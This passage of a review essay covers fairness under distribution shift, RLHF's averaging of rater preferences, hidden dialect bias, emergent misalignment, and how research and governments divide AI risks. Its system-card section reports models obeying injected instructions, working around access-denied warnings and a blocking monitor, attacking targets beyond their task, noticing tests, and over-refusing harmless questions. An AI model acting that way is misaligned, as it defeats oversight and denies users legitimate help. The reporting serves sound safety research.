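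The medical evidence concerns the reverse question, whether a fair model stays fair when conditions change. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise skin conditions from photographs sent to a telemedicine service in two American states. Accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on new cases from the same service, but by up to 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia.

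They then looked for what had changed. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40. Some conditions were more or less common even among patients of the same age and sex. The photographs also differed for patients with the same condition. For example, cases of one type of growth in women over 65 had a median of five images in Colombia and three in the United States. A change in patients' ages alone would not have widened the gaps if the model had received similar data in both places for patients of the same age and with the same condition, but the data differed.

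In their other test, within one Boston hospital, they trained a model on patients in general intensive care units to predict who would stay longer than three days, then tried it on patients in cardiac units. Accuracy varied by about seven points between age groups in both types of unit, but the model did not favor the same groups. Patients aged 45 to 64 were among those it predicted less accurately in the general units and more accurately in the cardiac units.

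They also adjusted the model's predictions to satisfy equalised odds across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap there shrank from 7 points to 0.8, but it grew to 11.4 in the cardiac units, which a check of the general units alone would have missed.

This is one repair in one hospital, with data from 2001 to 2012. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) examined the question on a much larger scale. They trained 3,456 models to find signs of disease in chest X-rays from Boston, and tested them on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. The models differed in the disease they looked for, the training method, and whether patients were grouped by age, sex, race, or sex and race together. The researchers measured unfairness as the gap between groups in how often a model missed an illness.

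With ordinary training, these gaps reached 30 percentage points between age groups. Several methods, including group DRO, could nearly eliminate them on the Boston data without much loss of overall performance. Ordinary models missed an enlarged heart about 20 percentage points more often in one age group than in another, and some of the corrected models closed that gap.

But fairness in Boston was often a poor guide to fairness elsewhere. Yang and colleagues compared the two for 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic. The correlation was positive but weak in three of them and negative in five, so in those five, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. The correlations ranged from 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age to −0.50 for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race. Overall performance, by contrast, carried over well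 in every case. A hospital could therefore confirm that an imported model was still accurate and miss that it had become unfair.

The results for race are less secure than those for age and sex, because only one of the outside datasets recorded patients' race.

Yang and colleagues also show that the gap between two groups in a new place equals the gap in the old place plus the difference in how much the model's performance worsens for each group. One model trained on the Californian X-rays misclassified ill men and women as healthy at almost the same rate, with a gap of 0.1 points. On the Boston X-rays, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, so the gap grew to 0.1 + 3.9 − 0.8 = 3.2 points. A correction based on the Californian data could not have accounted for the larger increase for women.

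Repairs that reduce the demographic information in a model worked better in new settings. Disease models often contain information about a patient's age, sex or race, even though they weren't trained to predict it, and the models that contained more of it tended to have larger fairness gaps. Yang and colleagues compared ways to choose a model using only the Boston data, then tested the chosen models in 42 outside settings. Picking the model with the least demographic information led to smaller gaps on average than picking the model that had been fairest in Boston. The training method that did best on average was one that removes this information.

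### When the two aims agree and when they conflict

Making a model more robust most clearly makes it fairer when the model relies on a false cue tied to a group. Gender was such a cue for hair colour in CelebA, and demographic information was probably one in the X-ray models. In the loan example, a month without income is a false cue for seasonal workers. If most of them belong to group B, a model that relies less on this cue will perform better in a town of fruit pickers and wrongly refuse fewer people in group B.

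This works only when the cue is false. Yang and colleagues note that sex directly causes some differences in disease, as with breast cancer, and that a model should then use it as much as its real effect warrants. They also found that fairness in missed diagnoses could conflict with other aims. When models had to identify healthy patients, those with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration.

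The aims are more likely to conflict when one group is harder to classify than another. In Xu and colleagues' proof, adversarial training shifted the boundary towards the harder class, even though both classes had the same number of examples. Group DRO instead prioritises the harder group, which can also cause needless errors. Suppose the files contain so little information about group B that every model misclassifies at least 28% of its members. Two models that reach this minimum score equally under group DRO, even if one misclassifies 12% of group A and the other 27%, because group B has the higher error rate in both cases. Choosing the second model would narrow the lender's gap between the groups, but it would make more errors on group A without reducing errors on group B.

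Differences in sample size cause another kind of conflict. Models overfit small groups more, so their training results for those groups are a less reliable guide to performance on new cases. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant that the developer chooses. The added term is ten times as large for a group of 100 examples as for a group of 10,000. On Waterbirds, this adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. When they set C too high, the small groups did better but the large ones did worse.

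Data from small groups can also look like errors or attacks. A traditional way to make a model robust is to discard unusual examples or give them less weight, in case they are mistakes or an attacker has planted them. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that their method instead gives more weight to examples with high losses. An attacker could exploit this by submitting false data that resemble a badly served minority, but a team that discards such data might remove the minority too. Hashimoto and colleagues describe it as an open question whether any method can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to this kind of attack.

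A small sample also makes the conflict hard to detect. If the lender tests its model on 100 seasonal workers and the model is right about 80 of them, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so a real gap of five points could go unnoticed. With 2,500 seasonal workers, the margin would be under two points. More records would also reduce overfitting to the group and make it easier to tell an unusual but honest application from one a broker made up.

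## Whether alignment training makes language models fairer and more robust

Alignment training has made language models less likely to say openly prejudiced things and harder to trick into misbehaving. It does less for people whose preferences differ from the majority's, and it can leave hidden stereotypes in place. Further training on a narrow task can also weaken its effects on behavior far outside that task. Most of the evidence on fairness comes from studies of models that have since been replaced, and most of the evidence on current models comes from the companies that make them.

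### From human ratings to a model's behaviour

Developers first train a language model on a huge amount of text, then on a smaller set of good example answers. The usual next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, set out step by step. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. From these choices the developer trains a second program, the reward model, to give every answer a score. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the reward model assumes that a rater prefers the first with probability

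exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The ideal result has a simple form:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability of answer y to prompt x before this stage, π(y | x) is its probability afterwards, and ∝ means "proportional to". β sets the strength of the penalty. When β is small, even modest differences in score greatly change the model's behaviour.

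Suppose the lender builds a chatbot to explain loan refusals and asks 100 people to compare a brief explanation with a detailed one. Seventy of them have salaried jobs and choose the brief version 90% of the time. The other 30 do seasonal work and want to know how the lender treats months without income, so they choose the detailed version 90% of the time. If everyone makes the same number of comparisons, the brief version is chosen in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of them.

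A single reward model that cannot distinguish between raters learns this 66% preference, which corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66. Nobody in the example has that preference. The salaried workers' choices imply a difference of 2.2 in favour of the brief version, and the seasonal workers' imply the same difference in favour of the detailed one.

Training the chatbot to produce higher-scoring answers can then exaggerate the majority's view. If the chatbot originally gave each version half the time and β is 0.2, it will now give the brief version 96.5% of the time, compared with 66% if β were 1. The seasonal workers therefore lose out both when the reward model averages the choices and when training pushes the chatbot towards the higher-scoring answer.

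Chakraborty and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable with a single reward model. For a group that makes up a share η of the raters and whose preferences stand out by an amount ε, the loss is at least proportional to ε(1 − η), so it is worst for small groups with unusual preferences. The proof assumes a fairly simple reward model, but they also measured the effect, using GPT-4 to play raters from two groups with different tastes. With equal-sized groups, the reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70.4% of the time. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, this fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

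Their overall accuracy in the ten-to-one case, 56.8%, weights the two groups equally. If the test had contained ten majority choices for every minority one, as the training data did, overall accuracy would have been about 69%. That is almost the same as the 68.6% they found with balanced groups, so a developer who checked only the average would have noticed nothing wrong.

### Protecting the raters whom the average ignores

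One remedy is to replace the average with a worst-group objective, as group DRO does for image classifiers. Chakraborty and colleagues train a separate reward model for each group of raters and then look for

max_π min_u F_u(π)

where F_u(π) is the average score that group u's reward model gives to the language model's answers, less the penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. Training thus improves the model for whichever group it currently serves worst.

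Unlike group DRO, this method does not need group labels. It assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that person's choices, retrains each model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats. In the experiments, it had sorted every simulated rater correctly after four rounds. Real people would probably be harder to sort, since the simulated raters were characters played by GPT-4 with clearly different instructions. The developer also still has to choose the number of groups.

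The main test used Tulu2-7B, a small open model, and three pairs of simulated groups. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers better than the original model's.

| Simulated raters | One reward model, groups at 10:1 | One reward model, groups at 1:1 | MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, majority | 55.1% | 56.0% | 57.5% |
| Pair 1, minority | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Pair 2, majority | 54.0% | 53.7% | 54.5% |
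| Pair 2, minority | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Pair 3, majority | 56.0% | 55.9% | 57.8% |
| Pair 3, minority | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

All three minorities in the 10:1 column are below 50%, which means GPT-4 rated the answers for them as worse after ordinary alignment training than without it.

MaxMin raised the minorities' figures by 10 to 15 points over that column. But Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained it on equal numbers from both groups, so the 1:1 column is the closer comparison. MaxMin's gains over the 1:1 column were 8, 2 and 3 points, and the two smaller gains could easily be chance because the test used only 50 prompts. Recruiting equal numbers of raters from both groups would have achieved much of the improvement.

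How much a worst-group objective can achieve also depends on whether the groups' wishes are compatible. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long-winded reviews, while MaxMin produced reviews that were positive and short. The lender's raters disagree more directly. If the chatbot had only the two explanations to choose from, MaxMin would give each half the time, so 70 people would get the one they prefer only half the time for the sake of the other 30. Whether that is fairer depends on whose intentions should count. If the chatbot could produce a brief explanation that offered further detail, it might satisfy both groups.

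*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoids some of this conflict by telling the language model which group it is answering. The method trains the language model directly on the raters' choices, without a reward model. As training goes on, it gives more weight to groups with higher accumulated losses.

A test of the method used Gemma-2B, a small language model, and survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the "preferred" answer was the most common one in that country, and the rejected answer was another option picked at random. The method improved accuracy for the country where the model did worst and narrowed the gap between countries. Two countries were already behind before preference training, so part of the gap came from the original model.

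In simulations, Ramesh and colleagues also tried giving small groups more weight. This made no difference when the groups were equal in size but wanted different things, whereas the worst-group objective still helped.

With this method, the lender's chatbot could give salaried and seasonal workers different explanations. To do so, the lender would have to ask people about their work or guess, and a guess based on someone's name or address could itself be unfair. The method also still averages within each group. If 55% of Egyptians choose one answer to a question and 45% choose another, the method trains the model to give Egyptians the first answer.

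Both methods have drawbacks. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that a worst-group objective can lower average performance, and that their method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and about equally hard to learn. *MPO* (2025), which proposes an alternative, describes MaxMin as requiring a lot of computation and prone to unstable training. GPT-2, Tulu2-7B and Gemma-2B are much less capable than current models, so the gains may differ in size on newer ones, but the averaging problem follows from the mathematics and does not depend on model size.

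### Bias that raters do not see

Even if all raters agreed, RLHF could still miss bias, because raters compare two answers to the same prompt and bias often shows only when answers to different prompts are compared. Suppose a chatbot marks job applicants' letters out of ten, and gives 8 to a letter in standard English but 7 to a letter with the same content in African American English. Either mark looks reasonable by itself, so a rater who sees only one letter has no reason to object. An openly racist remark is visible in a single answer, so raters can penalise it. One would therefore expect RLHF to remove open bias more thoroughly than hidden bias.

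*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) examined how language models respond to African American English when nobody mentions the speaker's race. The models' open statements about African Americans did not match their associations with the dialect, and their prejudice against the dialect affected their decisions about people.

This is a failure of robustness as well as fairness, because the model's judgement changes with a feature of the text that should not matter. It also breaks Dwork and colleagues' rule that similar people should receive similar treatment. More training on dialect might not fix it, because a model can interpret every word of a letter correctly and still rate the writer lower. The welfare agent that Tan and colleagues describe has a different problem, which is that it misinterprets what dialect speakers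 say.

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) found that most of the models it tested passed explicit tests of bias but still made racist, sexist and other stereotyped associations. Its method comes from psychology, where implicit bias means automatic associations that people do not intend and cannot easily control. Psychologists measure these by timing people's reactions to pairs of concepts, but the researchers gave the models a word association test instead. As *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes it, a prompt might contain two names, such as John and Sara, and a list of words for the model to associate with them, such as "professional", "baby" and "kitchen".

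The word test measures bias, not fairness, because a model that matches Sara with "kitchen" may still assess her loan application correctly. The dialect results are more worrying for fairness because they include decisions.

The associations probably come from the first stage of training, before any rater is involved. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points to much simpler programs that represent a word's meaning by the words that tend to occur near it. After training on ordinary text, these programs reproduced associations like those psychologists find in people.

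Alignment training does not seem to remove stereotypes from language models. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) measured a model's stereotypes indirectly and then had the model reflect on its own biased answers, so that both measures covered the same social groups. The models showed little stereotyping when they reflected (explicit bias) and a great deal when tested indirectly (implicit bias). Alignment training suppressed explicit bias but had limited effect on implicit bias. Larger models and more training data also reduced explicit bias, while implicit bias tended to increase. If that trend has continued, newer models will seem less biased in conversation but have stronger implicit stereotypes.

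There is some evidence that developers can counteract implicit social bias in language models. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* reports that reasoning before answering, as many current models do, selectively reduces this bias. In an example from *Could you be wrong*, asking ChatGPT whether it could be wrong led it to point out the bias in its own associations at once. Such a prompt helps only if someone thinks to use it, so a job applicant would not benefit if the employer took the first answer.

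### Narrow training with broad effects

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, training it a little further on examples of their own task. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning on a narrow task can cause broad misbehaviour, an effect known as emergent misalignment. For example, a model fine-tuned only to write code with hidden security flaws may give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

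Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model further for one purpose also changes its behaviour in other areas. It differs from goal misgeneralisation, in which the conditions change but the model does not. The practical question is how robust the earlier alignment training is to a small amount of new training.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for causes in the training process, the original model and the data. They first varied the learning schedule for one narrow task to see whether training could produce a model that learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned. They did not find a strong example. This suggests that a company cannot rely on adjusting the schedule to prevent emergent misalignment, although another task might give a different result.

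The misbehaviour varied across test questions. Before the narrow fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues recorded the model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text, while it read each question. These activations partly predicted how well aligned the model's answers would be after fine-tuning, so the weak spots were to some extent already present in the original model.

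One possible explanation is that narrow fine-tuning brings back behaviour that alignment training had hidden but not removed. If so, the fine-tuned model should resemble the pre-trained model, which has had no alignment training. Zhang and colleagues found some signs of a positive correlation between the two models' alignment scores, but the average scores usually differed by more than chance would explain. A return to the pre-trained model's behaviour therefore cannot be the full explanation.

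They also compared the activations before and after fine-tuning. The changes on the training examples overlapped substantially with the changes on the test questions. Fine-tuning had apparently shifted the model in a similar direction on both, which would help explain why narrow fine-tuning has broad effects.

Open bias would probably return in the same way, because the pre-trained model contains stereotypes that alignment training mostly suppresses. A general alignment score cannot confirm this because it combines many kinds of bad answer. A lender that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own refusal letters would have to repeat the bias tests, because the developer's scores are for the model before that fine-tuning.

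### What developers report about current models

Developers publish test results for a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's card for one Claude model covers bias, robustness and alignment in separate chapters. The bias section shares a chapter with child safety and mental health, and covers political even-handedness, election integrity and a question-answering test for social stereotypes. Resistance to malicious instructions is in the chapter on the safety of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Alignment has its own chapter. Another Anthropic card has the same layout.

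Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes training and evaluating Claude for bias in terms of political even-handedness, which it defines as treating opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. This standard covers how a model treats opinions, so a model could meet it perfectly and still mark down a letter for being written in dialect.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has separate sections for robustness and alignment, but several of its results belong to both. The table compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Lower figures are better.

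| What the model did | Section | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeyed harmful instructions hidden in outside content at least once in 15 attempts | Robustness | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Followed improper instructions it found on a message board | Alignment | 52% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning, such as an "access denied" error | Alignment | 64% | 19% |
| Tried to get around a second model that had blocked its action | Alignment | 5% | 0% |
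| Attacked a planted target outside its assigned task | Alignment | 55.4% | 0% |

The first two tests in the table measure nearly the same weakness. In both, a third party has placed instructions where the model will read them, and the model should ignore them. OpenAI classifies one result as robustness and the other as alignment. Its alignment training also teaches the model to recognise and resist such instructions, so in this case the same training serves both aims.

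The tests on warnings and blocked actions also measure robustness. OpenAI built them after Astra had finished training, so they test whether its good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. On these tests, Astra is more robust than Sol but still fails on nearly one warning in five.

Other results indicate that the good behaviour depends on the length of the work and the wording of the instructions. OpenAI tested "dots", agents powered by Astra that work for long periods, on chains of related tasks whose permissions changed along the way. With five tasks in the middle of the chain, the agent moderately overstepped its task in 8.6% of runs; with ten, it did so in 19.7%. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult security exercises in a simulated environment. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and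 in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The more explicit instructions mostly worked, but users often don't state such limits.

Robustness can also affect fairness through refusals. OpenAI notes that some of the high robustness scores of GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, may reflect a tendency to refuse more requests in general, including legitimate ones. On harmless biology questions, Luna avoided unnecessary refusals 95.8% of the time, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor. These overall rates don't show who received the extra refusals, but if they fell mainly on people who write in a second language or a dialect, the model would have become less fair as it became harder to misuse.

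Treating users differently is sometimes appropriate, however. OpenAI applies stricter limits to users under 18, and the card includes a separate set of tests for them. If the model scored the same for teenagers and adults on requests for age-restricted goods, it would be failing to follow its instructions.

### Whether newer training has solved the problem

Misalignment is partly a problem of older models. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, its monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 of them and by Sol in 73. Astra is also much harder to attack than Sol by OpenAI's own measures, but deliberate attacks can still defeat safety training, and OpenAI expects some jailbreaks to exist for any model of this type.

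The low rates are harder to interpret because Astra recognises tests more often than Sol does. In the replayed tasks, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such signs in about half of its samples when Astra reasoned for longest. It therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown signs of awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it unlikely that the whole improvement comes from Astra behaving better when it recognises a test, though a model can recognise a test without writing so.

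The argument that more capable models will solve these problems is weaker for fairness. A reward model given only the prompt and the answers cannot identify which raters disagreed, so greater capability alone does not stop it from averaging their preferences. A better model would help if the prompt contained a clue, such as the user mentioning picking fruit. The studies of dialect and word association date from early 2024, so they cannot establish how biased the models of late 2026 are. But the models in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* had also looked unbiased on the standard benchmarks of the time. A new model could therefore score well on a stereotype test in its system card and still have hidden bias. Checking for it would require repeating the dialect comparison on the new model.

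As alignment improves and serious misbehaviour becomes rarer, unfair differences in its rate between groups of users become harder to detect. Suppose a tenth of the 54,218 tasks had come from people who write in a dialect, and Astra's rate of serious misbehaviour was twice as high for them as it was overall. The monitoring system would have flagged about seven of their tasks instead of the three or four expected at the overall rate, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

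## What happens when researchers and governments divide the risks

Finding out whether a model misbehaves more often with people who write in a dialect requires studying misbehaviour and user groups together. Different research communities mostly study these two subjects. AI safety researchers work on alignment, robustness and loss of control, while AI ethics researchers work on fairness, accountability and the harm that existing systems do. Some governments have divided the risks in a similar way. There is good evidence that these divisions exist, but much less that they cause harm.

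### How far apart the two research fields are

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 3,555 papers from the two fields. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. The engagement score measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions, whether it supports or attacks them. The integration score measures how far the paper combines the concerns of both fields in one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low scores give four modes.

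| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Excluding 19 papers whose full text was not available, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged from the other field. Only 25% of ethics papers and 40% of safety papers mentioned the other field, most of them in passing. Ethics papers were more likely to be confrontational and made up 26 of the 32 confrontational papers. In one of these, Raji and colleagues argue that fears of losing control of AI assume that the systems work. Safety papers made up 38 of the 59 papers that connected the two fields.

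Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but a low score does not show that anyone refused. For example, a paper on a faster way to detect outliers has little reason to discuss AI ethics. The 95.4% figure shows that explicit discussion between the fields is rare, but it is weaker evidence of the reason.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the distance between the two fields by looking at who writes papers with whom. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5% of these papers contained keywords from both fields, and 83.1% of collaborations between authors stayed within one field. Just 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between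 the fields.

The 83.1% figure probably exaggerates the separation. Roytburg and Miller also give separate rates for safety and ethics, and the three numbers are consistent only if the calculation leaves out authors who work on both subjects or assigns each of them to one side. Authors who work on both made up 51% of the network.

### Shared work on values, but not on robustness

The two fields overlap most often on value alignment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh labelled each paper with the remedies it discussed. Moral reasoning appeared in 30.5% of bridging papers and 9.9% of disengaged papers, and reward models appeared in 25.4% and 10.1%, respectively. A typical bridging paper applies a method from safety research to a question from ethics, such as whose values a reward model should learn.

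None of the 59 bridging papers addressed robustness and adversarial resilience, compared with 20.2% of disengaged papers. At that rate, about 12 of the bridging papers would have addressed it, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The zero is probably due in part to the definition of bridging. Researchers do study robustness and fairness together, and about 30 papers in the collection concern fairness that breaks down when the data change. But under GPT-6 Luna's instructions, a shared topic did not count as engagement, and showing how weak robustness leads to discrimination was "not enough by itself" to count as integration. Yang and colleagues' work on chest X-rays, which tested whether fair models stay fair in new hospitals, would therefore probably have scored low on both scales.

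The labels for remedies could also have missed some papers. One researcher assigned them from titles and abstracts, so a paper that discussed robustness only in its later sections would not have counted. Each paper received at most three detailed categories, and nobody checked the labels independently. The result still suggests that researchers who compare the two fields mostly discuss values and governance, and seldom engineering.

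Fairness shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Discrimination was mentioned as a risk in 47.5% of bridging papers and 35.4% of disengaged ones. Yet methods for measuring or reducing unfairness were less common in all three rarer modes (18% to 25%) than among disengaged papers (29.7%). These differences could be due to chance.

### How reliable the sorting is

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the language model's scores on 272 papers: all 172 that it had first placed in one of the three rarer modes, and 100 chosen at random from the rest. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Agreement was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where their scores differed from the model's, they read its explanations and changed their own scores if persuaded. This raised kappa to 0.68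 and 0.62, but their revised scores were no longer independent of the model's.

The check is also weak evidence about how many bridging papers the model missed. Even if all 100 randomly chosen papers were correctly labelled as disengaged, the true error rate could be as high as about 3%, or around 100 papers, which is more than the whole bridging group. The main result would still hold, since moving 100 papers would leave more than 92% disengaged. Findings about what the 59 bridging papers have in common are less secure.

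The two collections are also hard to compare. The 1,775 ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two conferences since 2018. Safety has no comparable conference, so the 1,780 safety papers, which include preprints, came from an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A different choice of laboratories might have changed the finding that safety papers bridge the two fields more often (2.1% against 1.2%). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also left out work that calls itself "sociotechnical AI safety", although they consider it a natural candidate for bridging.

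### The case for separate fields and the case for joint work

Researchers who stay in separate fields can follow independent lines of inquiry, which a forced synthesis could weaken. Independence is especially useful for criticism, because a researcher who depends on safety laboratories for funding and co-authors may find it harder to say that a safety project rests on a false premise. Staying out of the dispute can also protect a project's funding from political quarrels and leave more time for technical work.

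Each side also objects to the other's priorities, as Roytburg and Miller explain. Some ethics researchers argue that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from helping people whom AI already harms. Some engineers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model. If both complaints are right, a merged field could have vague aims and neglect present harms, and two separate fields that each did their work well would be better.

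The argument for joint work is that AI ethics and AI safety, as separate fields, duplicate effort and miss problems that involve both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both fields were questioning what tests of AI systems can establish. Ethics researchers complained that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they are supposed to measure. Safety researchers found that a tool meant to detect whether a model represents a statement as true might instead detect whether the sentence contains a negation. Both are problems of validity, and a shared account of what makes a test valid could save each field from working it out alone.

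Researchers who work on these risks separately can also miss the side effects of a remedy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for reducing toxic language in language models have biased the models against marginalised groups. A team that measured only toxicity would miss this bias and report a success. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend systematic studies of how safeguards from the two fields interact and who is harmed when they conflict.

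Xu and colleagues, studying adversarial training, and Schrouff and colleagues, studying fairness repairs in hospitals, showed that remedies can have such side effects. But they found these problems without any merger of the two fields. The two studies of the divide between the fields did not compare joint teams with separate ones, so the claim that separation causes people to miss more problems is untested. One test would be to give the same system to both kinds of team and count the faults each found.

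Safety and ethics research may already be converging. The titles and abstracts of safety papers have become more like those of ethics papers, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all scientific papers sound alike.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It announced in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

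Kyle (2025), then Technology Secretary, explained the division in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. His department would address bias through other work, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways to reduce bias and discrimination. Kyle also accepted that dangers might come from AI models themselves and not only from people who misuse them, so alignment stayed within the institute's remit. The institute later tested whether GPT-6 Astra would attack outside software projects, a question of both alignment and robustness.

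This leaves nobody clearly responsible for questions that involve both safeguards and fairness. For example, a safeguard against weapons research might refuse harmless chemistry questions more often when the people asking write in a second language. The institute has the expertise to test safeguards, but bias is not its focus. The Fairness Innovation Challenge addresses bias, but Kyle's letter does not give it the job of testing the most advanced models.

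The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported an objection from Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. His concern is reasonable, but he was predicting the effects of the change, not measuring them. The agency's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start, and Kyle said its work would not change. If they were right, the announcement may have ended little research on bias.

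### Bias in American federal policy

US rules for government purchases still address bias, but the word now covers something different. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) attributes biased outputs to ideologies such as "diversity, equity, and inclusion". Ethics researchers usually use "bias" to mean a skew that works against some group of people. The order mainly addresses political slant in a model's answers, and its supporters see some efforts to make models fairer as a cause of that slant.

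The order sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" requires it to be nonpartisan. Vought (2025), the director of the Office of Management and Budget, told agencies how to apply them in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. He required new contracts to include the principles and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and add a way for staff to report violations. The guidance expires after two years unless the director extends it. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) implements the guidance for that department.

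Most of the requirements are ordinary paperwork. Agencies must ask sellers for an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, instructions for users and a way to send feedback. Agencies that want more assurance can ask for the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) observed that the guidance resembles the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts more than it resembles the politically charged order behind it.

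The two principles bring reliability and bias into one review, so an agency could check for factual errors and political slant together. But the guidance does not require anyone to compare how a model treats different groups. Its closest provision is a note that benchmarks will sometimes have to compare performance across languages. A chatbot that gave lower marks to letters written in African American English could probably pass if its answers were factually accurate and politically neutral. The guidance also leaves agencies to decide whether to apply the principles to other kinds of model, so a program that scores benefit claims could be exempt, though laws against discrimination may still apply.

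It could also discourage some alignment training. Developers are not allowed to deliberately build "partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Vought does not say whether training a model to avoid gender stereotypes would count. A cautious developer might do less of this training, but that is speculation.

The White House also told NIST, the US standards agency, to revise its voluntary framework for managing AI risks and remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change. In August 2026 the revision was still in progress, and the online version of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) still listed fairness as a characteristic of a trustworthy system. The ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026) reports that banking, software and other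 trade associations asked the government to keep the framework's core structure. NIST could remove the references to DEI and still keep fairness, so the effect will depend on the new wording.

NIST has divided the risks among different groups and documents. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, one task group in its consortium of outside organisations covers the bias and limitations of generative tools, and another covers chemical and biological security. In November 2026, NIST (2026) addressed robustness against attackers in a separate document, a draft classification of attacks on AI agents and ways to counter them.

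NIST's planned advice on responding to incidents may divide the risks further. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering one part on cybersecurity and possibly another on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. Some incidents would belong in both. For example, an attacker might alter a lender's records so that its model refuses reliable people in group B. A security team could remove the false records and close the case without contacting the people who had been refused loans. NIST could prevent this by having each part refer to the other. The advice is still being planned, so it is too early to call this a gap.

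### The European Union's AI Act

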